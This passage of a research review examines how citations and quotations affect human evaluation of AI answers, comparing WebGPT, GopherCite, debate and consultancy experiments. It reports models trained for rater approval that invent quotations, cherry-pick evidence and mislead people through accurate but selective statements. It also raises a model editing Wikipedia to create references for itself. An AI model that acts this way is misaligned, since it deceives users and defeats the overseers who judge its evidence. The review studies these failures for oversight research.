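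- Nakano and colleagues cut WebGPT's answers to 50 tokens and deleted any unfinished sentence. This may have removed false statements or important qualifications. It also left about 3% of answers empty, and those counted as true but uninformative.
- About 21% of WebGPT's answers were true but uninformative. GopherCite had almost none of these to raise its score for truth.
- The two systems started from different language models, and the teams ran their human evaluations separately.

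The gap in answers that were both true and informative (54% against 22%) is large enough that some of it is probably real. But the WebGPT results don't include a rating of support, so they can't show how many of WebGPT's false answers came with quotations that raters would have accepted.

### Questions that invite one-sided evidence

Nakano and colleagues suspected that the wording of a question influences the answer. They chose ten conspiracy theories and ten common misconceptions and wrote three questions about each, one sceptical, one neutral and one that assumed the belief was true. For the belief that a worm cut in half becomes two worms, the last was "How many worms can someone make by cutting one worm?" Three sizes of WebGPT answered all 60 questions. The researchers counted an answer as inaccurate if they could not easily verify more than about a quarter of its main or specific claims.

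Questions that assumed the belief tended to get less accurate answers, but the researchers considered the sample too small for firm conclusions. Answers from all three models rejected beliefs more often than they endorsed them, and the question's wording had no clear effect on this. The test therefore weakly suggests that loaded questions lead to less accurate answers, but not that they make WebGPT more likely to endorse the belief. The lower accuracy may simply reflect a lack of good pages to quote, for example when the question is how often the Illuminati meet under Denver airport.

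A neutral question can also produce a narrow selection of evidence. Of 64 answers to "What does a wedding look like?" from the version of WebGPT trained only by imitation, 20 mentioned America or Americans, and only four focused on another named culture. A rater checking those answers against their references could have found every sentence supported.

*DeepTRACE* measures one-sidedness on debate questions whose wording leans one way. It counts an answer as one-sided unless the answer includes at least one statement for the position and one against it. Despite their citations, the deep-research versions of GPT-5, YouChat and Copilot gave one-sided answers to 54.7%, 63.1% and 94.8% of these questions. The test is lenient, since a single opposing sentence is enough to pass. But some questions that sound like debates have a correct answer, and a one-sided reply to those may be right.

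Nakano and colleagues warned that their procedure rewards models for choosing references that raters find convincing, even if those references don't represent the evidence fairly. They saw early signs of this in how WebGPT accepted the assumptions in questions, though their small test is only weak evidence of this.

An automated checker that can answer only "supported" or "unsupported" cannot report cherry-picking. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes AI fact-checkers whose instructions include a separate label for conflicting evidence. The label also covers claims whose facts are confirmed by the evidence but which leave out context that would change the impression they give. The fact-checkers used this label less often than they should have.

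Developers could require a search for contrary evidence before showing an answer to a rater, for example by having an opponent quote evidence against the claim. The rater would have more to read but would not necessarily need more time. Short quotations for both answers made Parrish and colleagues' workers faster and more accurate, whereas two full AI outputs arguing for opposite verdicts did not help DeepMind's raters. Short quotations for both sides therefore look more promising than long arguments.

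Neither experiment compared quotations for both sides with quotations for one side, so neither measured how well searching for contrary quotations protects raters from cherry-picking. Such a search could also do harm on settled questions. For example, pages claiming that the Moon landing was fake are easy to find, and quoting one next to a historian could make the question look unsettled.

### Accurate statements that leave a false impression

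In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested how much an AI can mislead people when its instructions require accurate arguments. American participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with GPT-4o, which argued either for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

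When GPT-4o argued for the theory without a rule about accuracy, belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. In a separate study that added the rule, belief rose by 4.55 points. When GPT-4o argued against the theory under the same rule, belief fell by 11.0 points. Accurate arguments therefore moved people more than twice as far toward the truth as away from it, but they could still mislead.

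With the rule, 5.9% of the specific claims GPT-4o made in support of the theories were still rated false, compared with 22.8% without it. But false claims probably don't explain the whole effect, because belief also rose by 5.1 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims.

The 4.55-point average also combines two different outcomes. In about 15% of the conversations, GPT-4o did not argue for the theory as instructed, and often argued against it once it began listing accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When GPT-4o did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as without the rule.

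Costello and colleagues call using true statements to create a false impression "paltering". In the study without the rule, a second conversation that rebutted the AI's false claims brought belief below its starting point. Paltering leaves fewer false claims to rebut, so a correction has to supply the omitted facts.

These participants were chatting about a theory they already partly believed with an AI that was trying to persuade them. Raters who have quotations to check and are paid to look for errors may be harder to mislead. Replacing these raters with a language model would not necessarily help. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* that 12 of 14 models accepted over 65% of rumours, even though their evidence was accurate and no single piece of it established the rumour.

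### Showing more of the surrounding text

Accidental misquotation by omission seems to be rare, judging by the answers that Worledge and colleagues had GPT-4 build from quotations. But those answers weren't meant to persuade anyone, and nobody had selected the quotations for their appeal to raters.

Quotations from satire can also mislead. The EBU report describes how Gemini quoted a Radio France comedy segment as if it were news when a user asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Gemini had altered a few words, so a strict verbatim check would have rejected the quotation, but the exact words would have been just as misleading.

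Showing the sentences before and after a quotation could reveal many of these problems. A few more words are enough in the ferry example. A few more lines, or the programme's name, would probably show that the comedy segment was not serious. But a label doesn't always help, since GopherCite's raters could see the page title "Fahrenheit 451" and still ticked "supported".

More text takes longer to read, as in the CSIRO study, and raters may miss the part that matters, as in Si and colleagues' experiment. Neither study tested quotations whose meaning was changed by the surrounding text, where extra context should help most. An experimenter could test this by showing one group of raters only the quotations and another group the same quotations with their neighbouring sentences, some of which reverse the meaning, and measuring *t* and *f* for each group.

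If the surrounding text does help raters, an interface could show one or two sentences on either side of the quotation and let them open the rest of the page. Even reading the whole page would not protect them from cherry-picking, because the contrary study is usually on a different page.

### Which sources models prefer

GopherCite used whatever pages Google returned. Menick and colleagues considered limiting it to a fixed list of trusted sources but thought this would not work, because even Wikipedia contains errors and no list could cover every claim. Most people's lists would also have allowed the BBC and Radio France sources, though one was a 19-year-old article and the other was a joke.

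WebGPT's raters judged each reference individually, which could catch both problems. This takes time and sometimes expertise. Nakano and colleagues do not report how long raters spent on it or whether it made the final judgments more accurate.

By the time a rater sees a source, the model has already chosen it over others. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and organisations. They attributed each fact to a fictional source and measured how much the attribution changed the model's choice. The models generally preferred government sources, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers.

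These preferences are sensible when a model has no other information, but repeating a less credible source's information could lead models to prefer it over information from a more credible source. On the web, copied pages can make a single false report look like widespread agreement. Schuster and colleagues reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% with further training, while keeping at least 72.5% of the models' original preferences. They tested this on models, so it isn't known how much it would help a rater.

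A source's label also reveals nothing about the quality of the particular evidence. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models a workplace discussion in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps. In some versions, one source backed its figure with impossible statistics. For example, it reported a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03% from a sample of 2,400. An interval for a share of 75% in a sample that size should be about this wide:

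$$2 \times 1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{2400}} \approx 0.035$$

That is 3.5 percentage points, almost 60 times the reported width of 0.06. When the models reviewed a claim like this on its own, each identified the flaw at least 95% of the time, but in the group discussion they mostly ignored it. When a source with sound methods stood alone against the others, adding impossible statistics raised its influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did. In their reasoning, some models noticed the problem but still gave the source considerable weight.

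The effect of telling the models to check the numbers varied greatly from one model to another, although Pradhan and Goley conclude that it made them more sceptical of everything. They measured influence on a scale where 0 means following the other sources and 1 means following the source in question. For Claude Opus 4.5, the instruction lowered the influence of impossible statistics from 0.67 to 0.43, but that of valid statistics only from 0.68 to 0.63. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it lowered both by about the same amount. An instruction to verify may therefore be useful with some models, but developers would have to test it on good evidence as well as bad.

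Citing many pages doesn't guarantee a wide range of sources either. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) covers 2,848 answers from four AI search engines to questions about politics, health and the environment. The citations were concentrated on some websites, with a Gini index of 0.68, where 0 means every website gets the same number of citations and a value near 1 means one website gets nearly all of them. The index can't show whether the engines favour good websites or keep returning to familiar ones.

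### Claims that a short quotation cannot establish

Some claims are hard to support with a short quotation, even when the model quotes fairly from a good source. One example is the negative claim mentioned earlier, that no US president was ever an AI researcher. A single quotation about a president's AI research would refute it. Menick and colleagues therefore suggest accepting a negative claim if an opponent searches for a counterexample and fails. The rater would have little to read but would have to trust the opponent's search.

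Their example of a statistical claim is that less than 30% of Wikipedia's articles about plants contain the word "foam". Quoting articles without the word doesn't support this, because a model could find plenty of them even if the true share were 90%. Suppose instead that software picks 100 of the articles at random and finds the word in ten. The true share is then very likely between 5% and 18%, which supports the claim. The same count would not support it if the model had picked the articles. The evidence therefore depends on both the count and the random selection, and the rater can't verify either by reading a quotation.

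Even several good quotations may not be enough to support a claim without an argument that connects them. Suppose a model's output includes the claim that passengers on the morning ferry can catch the 9:15 train, with quotations from the ferry timetable, which gives an arrival time of 9:00, and the railway timetable, which lists the 9:15. Both quotations are genuine, current and correct, and a rater could check them in a few seconds. The claim is still false if the station is five kilometres from the harbour.

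## What happens when models are trained to satisfy raters who see evidence

A false answer backed by two sound quotations, like the one about the ferry and the 9:15 train, may be rare among the answers a model writes. But developers seldom use a random answer. They have a reward model pick the best of many answers, or they train the model until high-scoring answers become its usual ones. If raters mistake some kind of evidence for proof, both methods will favour answers that contain it, even if nobody intends to deceive.

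### How selection makes a rare error common

In this invented example, a model answers a question correctly in 70% of its attempts. In another 25%, it is wrong and its evidence is weak, so raters score these answers below every correct one. In the last 5%, it is wrong but its evidence is so convincing that raters score these answers above every correct one. The reward model predicts the raters' scores perfectly.

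Best-of-*n* returns a wrong answer if at least one of the *n* attempts is convincing and wrong, or if all of them are wrong with weak evidence:

$$P(\text{wrong}) = (1 - 0.95^n) + 0.25^n$$

Now suppose the developers add a verbatim check, and it exposes invented quotations in four fifths of the convincing wrong answers. Raters then score those answers as low as the weakly supported ones, so the share of convincing wrong answers falls from 5% to 1%.

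| Answers sampled | Wrong answer returned, no check | Wrong answer returned, with check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 19% | 5% |
| 16 | 56% | 15% |
| 64 | 96% | 47% |

A little selection helps because it removes weakly supported answers. After that, each extra attempt mainly adds another chance to find a convincing mistake. Developers who looked only at the ratings would not notice this, because the average score keeps rising up to 64.

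The check lets developers sample about five times as many answers before the error rate reaches the level it would have reached without the check. It also changes which errors get through, since every wrong answer that still beats a correct one now has a genuine quotation.

The example assumes that the attempts are independent, that the scores always rank the three kinds of answer in the same order, and that every question carries the same 5% risk. The last assumption matters most. Suppose one question in ten gets a convincing wrong answer half the time and the other nine never do. The average is still 5%, but best-of-64 fails on only about 10% of questions, which is better than taking a single answer. Real questions probably fall between these two cases, so 96% is close to a worst case.

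Reinforcement learning has a similar effect to best-of-*n*, limited by the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If that penalty has weight β, the ideal trade-off between score and penalty is to multiply each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where *r* is its score, and then rescale the probabilities to add up to 100%. Suppose that convincing wrong answers score one point more than correct ones, and weakly supported wrong answers score one point less. With β = 1, the share of wrong answers falls from 30% to 25%, but a weaker penalty raises it, to 37% with β = 0.5 and 80% with β = 0.25.

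### What WebGPT's and GopherCite's ratings could detect

In the invented example, the only problem is that raters approve false answers. In practice, the reward model can also give high scores to answers that raters would reject. Developers can detect that by asking raters again.

Nakano and colleagues found signs of this in WebGPT, writing that their reward model "can easily be overoptimized", especially by reinforcement learning. To reduce the need for human ratings, they trained a second reward model on separate data to stand in for raters. It predicted people's preferences well for answers picked by best-of-*n*, up to 64 attempts, but they consider it reliable only when reinforcement learning wasn't used. One explanation they offer is that the original reward model had learned mostly from answers written by imitation-trained models or picked by best-of-*n*, so it may have been less reliable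 on the kinds of answers that reinforcement learning produces.

GopherCite's falling plausibility on ELI5 looks like the same problem, because the reward model's score for the chosen answer could only rise as the number of candidates grew. Menick and colleagues found that plausibility stayed around 90% on Natural Questions, where the answer is often just a name. With such short answers, there is less room for a response that fits its quotation but doesn't answer the question. The ELI5 test had only 121 questions, though, so part of the decline could be chance.

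In both systems, raters noticed that something was wrong. But raters can't report errors that fool them, and the stand-in reward model can't detect those errors either, because it learned from the judgments of people who saw the same kind of evidence. WebGPT's good best-of-64 results therefore show that people did prefer the selected answers, but not that those answers were true more often.

To find out, developers would need questions with known answers. They could measure both approval and correctness for answers selected from 1, 4, 16 and 64 attempts. If approval kept rising with more attempts while correctness levelled off or fell, selection would be favouring answers that fool raters. Menick and colleagues had suitable data from their TruthfulQA test, but they reported truthfulness only for answers selected from 16 attempts.

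A capable model might create the evidence that raters want to see. Nakano and colleagues point out that a model able to fill in web forms could edit Wikipedia to produce a reliable-looking reference. If a model happened to do this during training, reinforcement learning would probably strengthen the behavior. They considered the risk very low for WebGPT, whose browser could only send searches and follow existing links. Many current AI agents can fill in forms, so developers who train them on live websites need to block such edits. Checking that a quotation matches its source word for word would not catch the problem, because the model's text would be on the page.

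### Training for approval with quotations and a time limit

Wen and colleagues tested whether this kind of training makes people accept more wrong answers. They used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, with two answers to choose from for each question. A Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters chose an answer and argued for it, often with quotations. The researchers first trained the model to imitate arguments people had written, then trained it against a reward model.

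They did this with two reward models. One was trained on people's ratings of arguments about stories, collected in Khan and colleagues' debate experiments. The other was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare chatbots on any subject.

Thirty-five evaluators then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They saw the question, the passage and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide. Wen and colleagues had hired 45 people and dropped those who did badly in a trial, particularly those who agreed with everything the model wrote. The researchers paid evaluators twice as much for a correct judgment as for a wrong one.

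| Reward model learned from | Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of story arguments | Wrong answers accepted | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Ratings of story arguments | Judgments that were wrong | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | Wrong answers accepted | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | Judgments that were wrong | 40.8% | 48.2% |

After training, the model's answers were barely more often correct than before. With the reward model based on story arguments, evaluators did worse than guessing. They used the full three minutes both before and after training, so less effort does not explain the change. Most evaluators made more errors after training (71% with one reward model and 76% with the other), so a few gullible people do not explain it either.

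The results also give a rough idea of what happened to correct answers. Overall approval rose by 6.0 points with the story-based reward model and 9.4 points with the Chatbot Arena one. If half of the answers were correct both before and after training, the changes in *t* (the share of correct answers accepted) and *f* (the share of wrong ones accepted) follow from the changes in approval and in the error rate:

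$$\Delta f = \Delta\text{approval} + \Delta\text{error} \qquad \Delta t = \Delta\text{approval} - \Delta\text{error}$$

With the story-based reward model, *f* rose by about 22 points and *t* fell by about 10. With the other reward model, *f* rose by about 17 points and *t* by 2. These estimates of *f* are lower than the table implies, partly because the table counts only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Both calculations still suggest that the new arguments made raters much more likely to accept wrong answers, but little or no more likely to accept correct ones. This is worse than if the arguments had only become more persuasive, which would have raised both *f* and *t*.

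### What the misleading arguments looked like

The trained model invented some of its evidence. One question was about redirecting funds to open-access journals, which anyone can read for free. The model chose the wrong answer, that publishers would receive more money, and supported it with a made-up quotation about a study that put the gain to the British economy at $1.7 billion a year. An evaluator agreed because of the "statement and statistics". Even if genuine, the quotation would have been poor support, since a gain to the economy does not mean that publishers earn more.

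Wen and colleagues report that the model also cherry-picked evidence. One question was whether characters called the Belphins in a science-fiction story were robots or an alien race. The model wrongly chose aliens both before and after training. Before training, it quoted a line about everybody being happy, and an evaluator noticed that this did not rule out robots. After training, it quoted lines about coming from beyond the stars, and the evaluator accepted the answer.

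Checking quotations word for word against the passage would have exposed the invented study but not a genuine line about the stars. Evaluators had the passage, but their interface didn't mark quotations as verified or unverified, unlike the one in Khan and colleagues' debates. Wen and colleagues don't report how many of the misleading arguments relied on invented quotations, so we can't tell how much a check would have helped.

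Training also removed a useful warning sign by making the model's arguments more consistent without improving its answers. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other. Si and colleagues had found that people without source text most often caught ChatGPT's errors by noticing such contradictions.

A separate experiment on computer programs shows that people can be misled even by evidence they gather themselves. The model earned its reward when its programs passed the two simplest tests for each problem. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. They accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs the model wrote before training and 47.9% of those it wrote after. One program passed all four tests that a student wrote, but only 26.8% of the full set, because the student had tested only easy cases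 much like the ones the model had trained on.

### Did the model have a fair chance to be right?

Wen and colleagues presented this as the result of a standard training procedure. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the QuALITY reward models were never given the passage. In the ICLR Blogposts critique, they also report that the training code cut each story to about 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. They asked GPT-4o to compare the shortened stories with the full ones, and it rated 86% to 88% of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to answer the question.

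When they re-ran the original code, the model learned to give the same answer, A or B, about 98% of the time. Such a model can hardly become more accurate, but it can still learn to write more convincing arguments for that answer. When the relevant part of the story is missing, the model may only be able to provide a quotation by inventing one.

An appendix to the original paper lists the reward models' inputs, and the passage isn't among them. But the paper does not discuss what leaving it out means for the results.

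The lead author told the critics that judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments hadn't seen the whole story either. But those judges had verified quotations, and in the debates they also had an opponent's arguments. The original researchers also replied that they made the reward models flawed on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. They added that many training systems shorten their inputs, and that nobody told the model to deceive people or directly rewarded it for doing so.

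This reply is partly persuasive, because GopherCite's reward model didn't see the source page either, so judging an argument without its source is a realistic choice for systems that cite evidence. But GopherCite had the page text when it wrote its answer, so it could earn a high score by being right, whereas the model in Wen and colleagues' experiment usually had no way to work out the right answer.

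The critics did not repeat the human part of the study, and nothing they found contradicts the result that people accepted more wrong answers from this model. They object to treating that result as typical, and their re-run supports them, at least for the Chatbot Arena reward model, the only one they tested. When they used a newer base model and had it reason before answering, the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell, even with most of the story missing. Chandna and colleagues still consider the underlying risk plausible.

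Neither team ran the most informative experiment for evidence-citing systems, which would be to give the model the whole passage, verify its quotations, train it for approval, and then measure how many right and wrong answers people accept.

### Rewarding correct answers instead

Wen and colleagues also trained a version of the model that they rewarded only for correct answers, regardless of how it argued for them. In a test on 160 of the questions, correctness increased and people's approval changed little. The false positive rate rose much less than it had with the flawed reward models. This suggests that most of the harm came from what the developers rewarded rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

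The gain in correctness is a little surprising if this version also saw only stubs. It may have learned from the few passages that were long enough, or from clues in the wording of the options.

However, the arguments did not become better evidence. They were often unconvincing, and many evaluators chose "unsure". A model can learn to answer correctly without learning to give evidence that helps people check its answers. Rewarding correctness also requires developers to know the right answers already, but they want supporting evidence mostly for questions they can't answer themselves.

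Using an automated checker to reward supported answers would avoid that requirement, but a model could learn to exploit the checker's mistakes in the same way. A check that developers use only for testing is harder to exploit, because training does not select for answers that happen to pass it.

### Do people trust an answer more because it has citations?

Nakano and colleagues worried that citations made WebGPT look more authoritative, so people might rely on it too much. Training will favour citations regardless of what they contain if raters do the same.

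Ding and colleagues had 303 people each ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. The citations appeared as small numbers, and hovering over one showed a web address. Software chose the pages after ChatGPT answered. The "valid" citations were the top search results for that answer, so they were probably on topic but did not necessarily support it. The random citations came from searches for other people's questions.

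Five citations increased trust no more than one did, and random citations lowered trust compared with valid ones. Random and valid citation numbers look the same until someone hovers over them, so the drop presumably came from the participants who looked, unless the groups differed by chance. Participants looked at a citation for fewer than 10% of the answers that had any, but 42% of those who were shown citations looked at least once. Seeing one irrelevant address may have been enough to lower their trust in later answers too.

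The finding that even random citations increased trust is less certain than it appears from the abstract. The only direct comparison in the main text is between answers whose random citations people had checked, which scored 7.55 on average, and answers without citations, which scored 7.73. That difference could easily be due to chance. Random citations seem not to have increased trust when people checked them, but few people did.

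The evidence for a general increase in trust is also weaker than it appears, because the statistical test treated more than 3,000 ratings as independent when each person gave about ten. Someone who trusts chatbots will tend to give high ratings each time, so the real uncertainty is larger than the test indicates.

### Citations and votes

Votes matter more for training than trust ratings because reward models learn directly from votes. Miroyan and colleagues found that people on Search Arena, the public comparison website, preferred answers with more citations. A one-unit lead in citations on a normalised scale raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 55% (coefficient 0.209). Length had a larger effect, with a one-unit lead raising the chance to about 58% (coefficient 0.334).

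The nearly equal coefficients for supporting and irrelevant citations can be converted in the same way. An answer with a one-unit lead in supporting citations would beat one with the same lead in irrelevant citations only about 50.5% of the time, other things equal:

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(0.29 - 0.27)}} \approx 50.5\%$$

Irrelevant citations may not have caused people to vote for an answer. In this analysis, a citation is "irrelevant" if the cited page neither supports nor contradicts the claim, but the claim itself may be true and useful. An answer with many such claims may have won because of its content.

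Other results suggest that voters weren't just counting citations. Models that reason before answering cited fewer sources than similar models that don't, apparently because they filtered out irrelevant pages, yet the three best models on the site all used reasoning. After accounting for the number of citations, answers that cited technology sites, community blogs or social media did slightly better with voters, and answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad or out of date for the question. One user who asked about sports news preferred an answer that cited a news outlet's sports pages.

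This may be sensible for sports news, but a reward model could learn to avoid Wikipedia in general. GopherCite's raters were told to treat Wikipedia as always correct, so a reward model trained on their judgments would presumably learn nearly the opposite. Neither rule is a good way to judge a particular claim.

The researchers also tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search on a general chatbot site, where they hid the search version's citations to avoid influencing votes. The version with search won 26% of 544 comparisons and the version without it won 28%, with the rest tied. On Search Arena, where citations were visible, models with search beat Gemini without search by 40% to 29%. The difference could be due to the citations, but Search Arena's users also asked questions that needed more searching, and Gemini faced different opponents there. Showing the same answers to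 the same kind of users, with citations visible to only half of them, would isolate the effect of the citations.

### Changing the display without changing the vote

Showing evidence in more detail may not make people more careful. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface for questions about scientific papers that breaks an answer into claims and links each one to claims and evidence in the source. Participants used both this interface and one with ordinary source citations. They trusted the AI significantly less after using the detailed interface, but were no less confident and relied on its answers just as much. They liked the idea of a detailed breakdown but found the screen cluttered, especially when time was limited.

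This is a problem for training because the reward model learns from people's choices. If a rater has doubts about an answer but still picks it, the reward model learns the same thing as if the rater had trusted it completely. A display that only makes people feel more cautious would leave the training signal unchanged.

Most chatbots don't make it easy to check their sources. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) covers 1,517 references in nine systems and concludes that current designs often reduce references to "static decorations". Votes from people using such interfaces probably reflect how an answer looks more than whether its sources support it.

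Some researchers want to train models to cite the way people prefer. *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) compares which parts of a text people and models identify as needing a citation. It aims to control how often models cite, since too few citations prevent checking and too many can make an answer tiring to read and lead to worse decisions. Citing this way could save raters time. But people presumably want citations for claims they doubt, so a model that followed their preferences could leave false claims uncited when they sound obviously true.

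Raters may also share a model's bad habits. Van Dort and Heuss report in *How Do LLMs Cite?* that the model they examined relied heavily on shallow cues to decide what to cite, such as whether the passage and the statement mention the same person or thing. A hurried rater might use the same shortcut and accept a passage because the right name appears in it. Training on that rater's judgments would reinforce the model's habit.

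## Giving an opponent the chance to quote against the claim

A rater who sees only the quotations a model selected can't tell what the model left out. An opponent who has read the same source and wants a different answer to win has a reason to point out the omissions. In a debate, two people or models argue for different answers before a judge who knows less than they do, and each can quote what the other omitted. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one person or model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half of the time.

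### Choosing sentences for an assigned answer

The earliest of these experiments, reported by Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019) in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, used quotations without arguments. Each program defended one answer to a multiple-choice question by picking sentences from a passage. The questions came from English exams for Chinese students, and teachers had written the wrong answers to look plausible. A question-answering model acted as the judge. In the basic version, a program tried every sentence in the passage and kept the one that made the judge most likely to choose its answer. Other versions learned to predict a sentence's effect on the judge.

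In one passage, a man and a woman talk about machines that will be hard to tell from humans. The question is what they are talking about, and the options are computers in the future, people's imagination, and possible changes in the future (the correct answer). For each option, the programs found a sentence that made the judge more than 99% confident in that option, and all the sentences were genuine.

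People were harder to convince. They answered 100 four-option questions, each after reading a single sentence chosen to support one option.

| What people saw | Chose the supported answer when it was right | Chose it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No sentence | 52.5% | 15.8% |
| Sentence chosen by the best program | 74.6% | 31.1% |
| Sentence chosen by a person | 75.1% | 30.4% |

The program's sentence made people 22 points more likely to choose a right answer and 15 points more likely to choose a wrong one. This one-sided evidence was therefore partly informative and partly just persuasive.

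Perez and colleagues then let the programs compete. Each picked a sentence to support its own answer, and people saw all of the sentences together. With the best programs, people answered 73.2% of the questions correctly from an average of 3.3 sentences. They got 82.3% right with the full passage, which averaged 18 sentences, and 52.5% with no passage.

But the competition itself may not have helped. The 73.2% is the best result from eight kinds of program, and the worst reached only 65.7%. On these short passages, people still got 69% to 70% right when software ignored the answers and just picked the sentences most similar to the question.

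### Debates between people

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used human debaters, most of them members of a university debate team. They argued over questions about science-fiction stories from QuALITY, the dataset that Wen and colleagues later used. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. In each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the interface highlighted as verbatim. Consultants had twice the space, so that judges could read the same amount of text in both formats. Judges could ask questions and decided when to stop.

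Judges finished by stating how likely they thought each answer was. If a judge gave the right answer a probability of *p* after *k* extra rounds, the score was

$$\log_2 p - 0.05k$$

A judge who stops immediately, with 50% confidence in each answer, scores −1. After two extra rounds, a judge who is 80% sure of the right answer scores −0.42, and one who is 80% sure of the wrong answer scores −2.42. The formula rewards judges for stating their real confidence and for stopping when more quotations seem unlikely to help.

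| Format | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Newly quoted characters per round | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 84% | 2.7 | 362 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 74% | 4.0 | 402 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 78% | 3.8 | 127 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 80% | 4.2 | 169 | −1.16 |

Judges did better with human debates than with human consultancies, although they saw less of the story (3.5% versus 5.8%). In consultancies, the consultant chose all of the quotations. Consultants arguing for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. If right and wrong assignments were equally common, judges' average accuracy of 74% in consultancies implies that they accepted about 88% of right answers.

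In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. This happened even though the judges could question the consultant and knew that the consultant might be hiding something.

An opponent can fix this only by finding the missing passage. In 46% of the mistaken debates, the debater with the right answer did not use important evidence from the story. In 25%, the judge ended the debate after one round, before either side could reply. These percentages are rough because there were only about 25 mistakes in each format. The 10-point gap in accuracy is also uncertain (p = 0.04), partly because the researchers introduced consultancy months after the debates had started and the participants changed over time.

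Debate had no advantage with GPT-4. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new text per round as people did, and between a quarter and a third of its quotations were repeats. It was also bad at defending wrong answers, and an opponent has little to add when the deception is already obvious. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one.

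### Persuasion with and without an opponent

Khan and colleagues got better results from AI debaters soon afterwards. They used a stronger model, GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote 16 versions of each argument. A model that hadn't seen the story then picked the most persuasive one. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Judges who could question the debaters did no better than judges who read the finished debate. When a language model was the judge, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%.

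The researchers also varied how persuasive the models were, measured by how often the judge chose the answer a model defended. Language-model judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive.

The rating system that Khan and colleagues borrowed from chess helps explain the difference. Let *R* be a model's rating when it defends right answers and *W* its rating when it defends wrong ones. If the model debates a copy of itself, the judge chooses the right answer with probability

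$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(W - R)/400}}$$

The judge's accuracy depends only on the gap between the ratings. It is 64% when the right answer leads by 100 points and 76% when it leads by 200. Choosing persuasive arguments raised accuracy because the arguments for right answers improved more than those for wrong ones. If both ratings had risen equally, accuracy would have stayed the same. A consultant, however, has no opponent to offset its persuasiveness. As the judge accepts more of what it argues, the shares of right and wrong answers accepted both approach 100%, and accuracy falls towards 50%.

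Selecting for approval therefore doesn't always make raters less accurate, though it did when Wen and colleagues trained a model that argued alone. But the debaters had been trained to be honest, which may have held back the side arguing for the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model with eight billion parameters to win debates. The training rewarded it for convincing a language-model judge that couldn't see the story, whether its answer was right or wrong. The judge's accuracy still rose by 4 points, and the model's speeches contained 96% more quoted words. When they trained the same model as a consultant, it became more convincing but the judge did not become more accurate. By the end of training,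 98% of the quoted material in the consultant's second speech was repeated from its first. Repeating quotes probably works less well for a debater, because the judge can compare its speech with an opponent's that has better evidence.

### Quotations without arguments

Khan and colleagues also tested how much the quotations mattered. GPT-4-Turbo played the debaters, the consultant and the judge in three versions of the task, with only quotations, only arguments, or both. In both debate and consultancy, the judge was most accurate with only quotations, less accurate with quotations and arguments together, and least accurate with only arguments.

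A model defending the wrong answer can invent events in the story if it presents only arguments, and the judge has no way to check them. If it can present only quotations, it has to find real lines that suit its answer, which is usually harder than finding lines for the right one. Adding arguments to the quotations lets it explain those lines misleadingly. The researchers still kept the arguments in their main experiments because that format is more natural for people to read.

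This comparison used only a language model as the judge, so human judges might not do better with quotations alone. Still, opposing arguments did not help people in the single-turn experiment or in DeepMind's study.

Language-model judges also sometimes accepted quotations that software had marked as unverified, against their instructions. Khan and colleagues reworded the instructions to reduce this. Deleting unverified quotations before they reach the judge would be more reliable.

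### Does it help when the two sides reply to each other?

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) report the main negative result in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. After their single-turn experiment, they hired professional writers to add a round of counter-arguments. Sixteen judges, the better half of a pilot group, had up to five minutes for each judgment and could look at the story. They always saw quotations for both answers but saw the arguments only some of the time. The table shows their final judgments under two scoring rules, the second of which encouraged them to abstain unless at least 75% sure.

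| What judges saw besides the story | Scoring rule | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations | Ordinary | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
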